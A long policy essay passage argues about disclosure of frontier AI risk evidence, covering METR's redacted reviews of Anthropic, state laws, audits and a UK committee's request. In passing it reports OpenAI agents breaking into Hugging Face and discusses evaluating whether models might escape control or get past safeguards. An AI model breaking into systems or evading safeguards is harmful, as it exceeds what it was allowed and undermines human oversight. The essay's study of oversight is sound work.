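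A legislature could close this gap by making developers justify safety redactions as well. They would have to identify who might misuse the information and how, and show that a narrower redaction would not prevent the misuse. The test should be stricter for claims about competition between developers than for claims about weapons or cyberattacks, because nearly every valuable trade secret in AI could help another developer go faster. If that risk were enough to justify a redaction, the public-safety exemption would protect nearly everything the trade-secret exemption does, and Hattingh's exception would achieve almost nothing.

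Legislators should also specify some facts that developers must report, because a developer that decides what goes in its summary can omit an unfavorable result without redacting anything. These facts could include known safeguard failures that the developer has since fixed, the results of dangerous-capability tests, and its best estimate, with a range, of how much AI is accelerating its research.

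### Are the risks too uncertain to create a duty?

The solvent company's engineers calculated a one-in-a-thousand chance from tests of a reactor. Nobody can test a frontier model in the same way to learn the probability that it or its successors will cause a catastrophe. Experts' estimates vary enormously, and many are personal judgments. A developer could argue that it can't have a duty to warn people about a danger nobody knows how to measure, and that publishing such guesses would frighten people or lead to bad laws.

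The worry about misleading people is reasonable. METR said it would not have been surprised by figures of 1.3 or 3, and within days Mowshowitz was reporting them as a confidence interval, which suggests they were calculated. Cotra wrote in her article's subtitle that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) within a year. Readers can easily remember that forecast but forget that it depends on the acceleration compounding.

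Much of what developers withhold consists of facts they already know. Anthropic knew whether its filters were running on contractors' conversations, what score a model had received in a test, and what estimate its researchers had written down. A duty to disclose these facts does not depend on anyone knowing the probability of a catastrophe.

Where the probability does matter, uncertainty can strengthen the case for a warning. Suppose a warning would cost a developer $10 million and let governments reduce the damage from a $100 billion disaster by 1 per cent, or $1 billion. The warning is worthwhile if the chance of the disaster is above 1 per cent. If we think 0.1 per cent and 10 per cent are equally likely, the average is about 5 per cent, and the warning is worth about $50 million. Almost all of that value comes from the high estimate, so someone who wants to dismiss the warning has to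 show that the high estimate is wrong, not just that it is uncertain.

This reasoning needs a limit, because anyone can invent a high estimate of the risk, and a developer should not have to publish a warning each time someone does. It is much harder to justify ignoring evidence from the developer's own tests or from investigators it invited in. In a letter, White called METR's findings serious and broadly agreed with its conclusions, and Anthropic's own safety policy applies a threshold to this kind of estimate. If a company trusts an estimate enough to guide its own decisions, it can't reasonably withhold it from the people at risk on the grounds that it is unreliable.

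Developers can also reduce some of the uncertainty themselves. In March, METR objected that the main evidence for a limit on what Opus 4.6 could do on its own was a small survey of Anthropic's employees. Better tests would have narrowed the uncertainty. Publishing evidence would not always narrow it. METR found that much of what Anthropic redacted in November had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained unsure what it meant. But when experts disagree about the same evidence, the public has more reason to want other experts to see it.

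## Is it enough to tell a regulator or an outside evaluator?

A company can let other experts examine its evidence without publishing it. The solvent company could show its test results to a safety inspector who has promised to keep them secret, and an AI developer could do the same with an outside evaluator. This is limited disclosure, the release of information only to someone bound to confidence. The argument for it is:

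- People outside a firm want hazard information mainly so that somebody will reduce the danger.
- An expert can use the information to check the danger and get the firm to reduce it.
- If the expert must keep the information secret, competitors and attackers learn nothing.
- Limited disclosure therefore protects outsiders about as well as publication would, and costs the firm much less.

An inspector can often interpret a company's records better than a resident, who may not know whether the corrosion in a photograph matters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publication alone can't create justified trust in AI developers, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. It points out that companies already show sensitive files to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security specialists they hire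 to break into their systems.

### What an inspector can't do for the town

Suppose an inspector reads the files of the larger plant in the earlier calculation, where the expected harm is $50 million a year. She makes the company fit a valve that halves the chance of a release, so the expected harm falls to $25 million. If residents were also warned what to do when the siren sounded, a release would do half as much damage. The warning would save another $12.5 million a year and costs only $2 million. It is less valuable once the valve is fitted, but still well worth giving, because residents have to take some precautions themselves, such as closing their windows.

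The argument from self-protection therefore requires the company to tell residents whatever they could act on themselves. Consent requires it too. Showing its files to an inspector doesn't give the company the town's consent, just as explaining an operation to the hospital's safety officer doesn't give a surgeon the patient's consent. Residents could authorise their council to decide for them, but they would first have to know there was a decision to make.

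The argument that people should have a say in shared risks is more compatible with limited disclosure, since officials can act for the residents. But the residents then need a way to judge the officials. In August 2006 GlaxoSmithKline gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an analysis suggesting that its diabetes drug Avandia raised the risk of heart trouble caused by poor blood flow by about 30 per cent. The public heard about the danger the following May, when the cardiologist Steven Nissen and his colleague Kathy Wolski published their own analysis, which relied heavily on trial results that the company had posted online after a legal settlement with New York. The FDA issued a safety alert the same day.

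The FDA restricted the drug in 2010 and lifted most of the restrictions in 2013, after experts re-examined a later trial and did not find the same danger. The agency may have been right to hesitate in 2006, but patients couldn't tell at the time whether it was being careful or slow, because they didn't know it had a decision to make.

### When someone else can stand in for the people at risk

Residents could do nothing with some of the facts in the company's files, such as the alloy in a relief valve. Other facts, such as a diagram of the control system, might help a saboteur. It is reasonable for somebody else to examine these on the residents' behalf if that person meets five conditions:

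- She is independent, so the company can't reward or punish her for what she finds.
- She has the expertise to know what to ask for and to recognise a bad answer.
- She has full access, so the company doesn't choose which papers she reads.
- She, or someone she reports to, has the power to make the company reduce the danger.
- She is free to tell the public when she disagrees with the company, even if she must leave out some of her reasons.

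An inspector who lacks only the power to act can see that the valves are corroding but can't make the company fix them. If she can't report disagreement, the residents won't know whether she approved the reactor or the manager ignored her. Freedom to report can partly make up for a lack of power, because newspapers and voters may put pressure on the company, as they did on fracking companies. But it can't make up for a lack of access, because she can't dispute figures she hasn't seen.

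The inspector can also report her view of the risk without revealing the company's trade secret. If she announces that she thinks the risk is five times the company's estimate, a competitor learns nothing about how to make the solvent.

### METR's terms

METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's redactions, has worked under several sets of terms in 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. The companies had no right to approve the report, though some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its evaluations for approval. But the companies could redact any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could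 also leave the pilot without the public learning it had taken part.

If companies can silently withdraw from an inspection, the report can be misleading even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose five companies that make solvents invite the same inspector, and the one with the worst reactor withdraws when it sees what she has found. Her report then describes four fairly safe plants, and readers conclude that the industry is fairly safe.

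METR said it accepted these terms because it depends on good relations with the companies, and that this dependence affected how it designed the pilot and how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It stands by its conclusions, but said that future assessments need clearer standards for what the assessor and the public should see.

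The terms for METR's November reports on Anthropic were better. Anthropic could still redact anything non-public, but METR had the right to say that material had been redacted and whether any finding depended significantly on it. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. Readers can therefore tell that evidence is missing and roughly how much it matters, but they still can't check whether METR interpreted it correctly.

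Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains why this is a serious loss. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so an evaluator's verdict is a scientific judgment that other scientists should be able to dispute. If evaluators publish their evidence, outsiders can tell rigorous evaluators from friendly ones, and developers can learn from one another's safety work. METR had earlier investigated how OpenAI's AI agents came to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cotra said that anyone who read that report carefully could interpret it about as well as she could. The November report is too heavily redacted for readers to do this.

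### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as information about computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead examine this material and publish their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic wants the evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does.

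Six METR employees now have company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), though Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Working in the building brings them much of the way to full access, because they may learn of documents they would not otherwise have known to request.

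Independence is harder to secure. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. It has also engaged the consulting firm Accenture, which separately helps clients use Anthropic's models. If such a firm wrote a critical report, it could lose other business as well as its evaluation fee.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges says an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

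Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place in banks. Gyges is right that the comparison makes the arrangement look better than it is. A bank can't make its supervisor leave, and a supervisor who finds a serious problem can get the government to order the bank to fix it. METR can publish its disagreement but has to rely on others to act.

Gyges goes too far in suggesting the plan looks like an attempt to evade oversight. In November METR publicly disagreed with parts of Anthropic's risk report, and a company trying to avoid scrutiny would have done better to keep METR out. Still, the public can rely on this arrangement only while Anthropic chooses to continue it, and Anthropic has the most reason to end it when the findings are worst.

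### Confidential reports and compulsory audits

A law can prevent a developer from withdrawing. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. The office may show them only to staff who need to see them, and the public can't obtain them through a records request.

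This gives a public body information it would not otherwise have, but it meets few of the conditions. The developer writes the summary, and the act gives the office no power to inspect the files behind it or to order the developer to stop using a model. The office also can't easily tell whether a summary is complete. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither SB 53 nor the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies what developers should reveal about their internal use of models.

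They propose a list of questions for developers to answer, including:

- What kinds of work do the models do, and how long do they work without human direction?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review?
- What safeguards apply, and has anyone tested whether a model could get past them?
- Which uses has the company forbidden, and who has access to the models?

Developers would publish broad answers and give the sensitive details to regulators or auditors in confidence. They could keep how a new model relates to existing ones confidential for a short time, then publish it. If figures on computing power would reveal a company's strategy or push its competitors to go faster, only the regulators or auditors bound to confidentiality would see them.

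Charnock and colleagues concede that confidentiality can't remove a developer's worry that a regulator may read the details and be alarmed. That worry is hardly an objection to telling the regulator, because the town needs an inspector who can be alarmed by what he reads.

Illinois's frontier AI law, signed in July 2026, is the first in any US state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). An auditor can compare what a developer has written with what it does, which an official can't do with only a summary.

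The value of the audits will depend on what the auditors see. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more non-public information and look at the whole company as well as its models. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth. A clean audit in 2028 may therefore mean only that the auditor found nothing wrong in the material the company supplied.

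Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or the software around it can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. A yearly inspection suits a reactor that changes little in a year, but a developer may replace its best model several times between audits. Brundage and colleagues recommend continuous automatic monitoring and extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident.

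The best-known danger in auditing is that the company being audited pays the auditor. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after concealing its debts. In response, Congress created a public board to inspect and discipline the auditors of listed companies.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. They would also require auditors to disclose their financial relationships, wait before taking a job at a developer, and work on standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. Several of the group work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR, and might gain from a law that required more audits. But their proposals are easier to trust because they would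 also restrict those organisations.

### The committee that asked for the full report

People at risk from AI elect legislators but didn't choose METR and can't replace it, so the request from Liam Byrne's House of Commons committee is a useful test of limited disclosure. Byrne wrote to Anthropic on 27 November 2026. According to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026), he asked for the complete METR report by 4 December or an explanation of each redaction.

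White refused on 4 December, citing the risk of helping competitors as the reason for all the redactions without addressing them individually. Byrne replied with a request for a confidential copy, writing that his committee "must have access to evidence that allows us to judge the risks" to the country and its constituents. He thought White's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

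The committee is independent of Anthropic and free to criticise it. It lacks METR's technical knowledge, although it can appoint specialist advisers. It also has little power. It can send for documents, but the House of Commons last fined anybody in 1666, and the committee would struggle to enforce an order against a company based in California.

Anthropic might reasonably worry that eleven MPs and their staff would guard its forecasts and measurements less carefully than METR does. It could let them read the report in a locked room without taking copies, or brief them on the evidence with METR present. Either option would let elected representatives question METR's judgment, which the public currently has to take on trust.

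### Sharing a regulator's files with other researchers

Limited disclosure can include more than one recipient. Drug companies give the FDA the results of their trials, which they often regard as trade secrets. In *The Big Data Regulator, Rebooted* (2021), the law professors Christopher Morten and Amy Kapczynski argued that the FDA already has the legal authority to share much of this data, and that it could give independent researchers access on condition that the researchers protect patients' privacy and don't use the data commercially. Morten extended the idea to other regulators in *Publicizing Corporate Secrets* (2023), arguing that they could share companies' secrets with people who want them for public purposes and agree to binding limits on their use.

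Under such a scheme, a university chemist could read the solvent company's tests after promising not to help a competitor. She might then announce that the engineers had underestimated the chance of a release by a factor of three. This is a better way to check evaluators' judgments than relying on one inspector's report, because readers with different opinions can examine the same file. In the Avandia case, outside researchers could have examined the company's analysis in 2006. The scheme also leaves the company little ground to demand compensation for a taking, since its competitors would gain almost nothing.

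The company must not be able to veto what the researchers publish, though it can fairly ask to check that their drafts don't reveal its recipe. A researcher who later joins a competitor is a harder problem, because she can't forget what she read. This problem is worse in AI than in most industries, since many of the people best able to interpret the evidence work for developers or may soon. The waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues recommend for auditors would also help with researchers.

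A regulator also can't share data it doesn't have. The FDA has trial results because companies can't sell a drug without its approval, whereas California's Office of Emergency Services has summaries. To create a scheme like Morten and Kapczynski's for AI, legislators would have to require developers to hand over test results and incident records, then let the regulator share them under conditions.

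### Leaks, capture and lack of skill

Each additional person who sees a secret increases the chance that it leaks. Suppose each person has a 1 per cent chance per year of leaking a training method worth $500 million. A developer that showed the method to twenty people would lose about $100 million a year on average. If it showed them only safety measurements, and a leak of those would cost it $20 million, the average loss would be about $4 million a year. The risk of leaks is therefore a good reason to keep training methods from people who don't need them, but a much weaker reason to keep safety measurements from a regulator.

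Evaluators attract attackers because they hold several companies' secrets. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at the expense of METR, an evaluator. In May others probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security (METR 2026).

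METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes the precautions METR takes. Only the researchers involved in an evaluation can see an unreleased model's answers, and they refer to the model by a code name such as "playful-panda", even among themselves. Staff practise answering awkward questions and are told not to comment on a company on the basis of non-public information, except in official publications. Because an evaluator who finds something alarming therefore can't mention it to a journalist or a colleague elsewhere, the freedom to publish official disagreement is even more important.

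Capture, in which a watchdog comes to serve the industry it oversees, is harder to detect than a leak. It doesn't require bribery. People who hope to work for a company, or who eat lunch with its staff every day, may give it the benefit of the doubt. In a House of Commons (2026) letter, Chi Onwurah, who chairs another of its committees, objected when Matt Clifford took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. ARIA doesn't regulate Anthropic, but Onwurah asked what would stop commercially valuable information from passing between them. A company that worries about public bodies leaking its secrets to rivals should also want strict rules on such appointments.

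Even an honest watchdog may lack the skill to do the job. Governments have trouble matching the salaries that AI developers pay, and developers understand their own systems best. Britain's AI Security Institute is a partial exception. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the AI safety report from Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, calls it an internationally recognised centre of expertise in testing AI. But the institute isn't a regulator, and the committee points out that developers' voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee it access to models before release, or action when it and a company disagree about safety.

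Legislators can also have trouble supervising the experts. In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026), as Byrne's committee was then called, complained to the institute's director that it had waited almost two months for confirmation of a meeting it had requested in July.

These objections are reasons to choose recipients carefully and to have more than one. They also weaken the claim that telling a regulator makes publication unnecessary, because without publication the public's protection depends on a few people being honest, skilled and attentive. If an inspector misses a corroded valve and it leaks, residents who have read a safety leaflet will still know to go indoors.

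### People abroad

Suppose the solvent plant stands two miles from a border and the wind usually blows toward the neighbouring country. The inspector answers to a government that people there can't vote for, and she may care more about jobs at the plant than about their health. Many European countries have addressed this problem through a 1992 convention on industrial accidents, which requires that people in a neighbouring country who could be hurt get adequate information about the plant and the same opportunity as local residents to comment on its safety.

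No comparable treaty covers frontier AI, and the people a catastrophe might hurt could live anywhere. The Commons committee notes that most developers of the most advanced models are headquartered in the United States or China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to the AI Security Institute for testing. The institute has since tested a later Anthropic model before its release, but British law still doesn't guarantee the institute access to the next one.

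Britain has an institute that developers want to work with. Most countries have nobody with the expertise to read a confidential report, even if a developer were willing to send one. Their governments could appoint a shared body of experts. The Commons committee has also asked for evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which Britain might pursue when it chairs the G20 in 2027. Until such a body exists, a person in Nairobi or Lima has no representative among those who see the evidence, and can learn only what developers and their evaluators publish.
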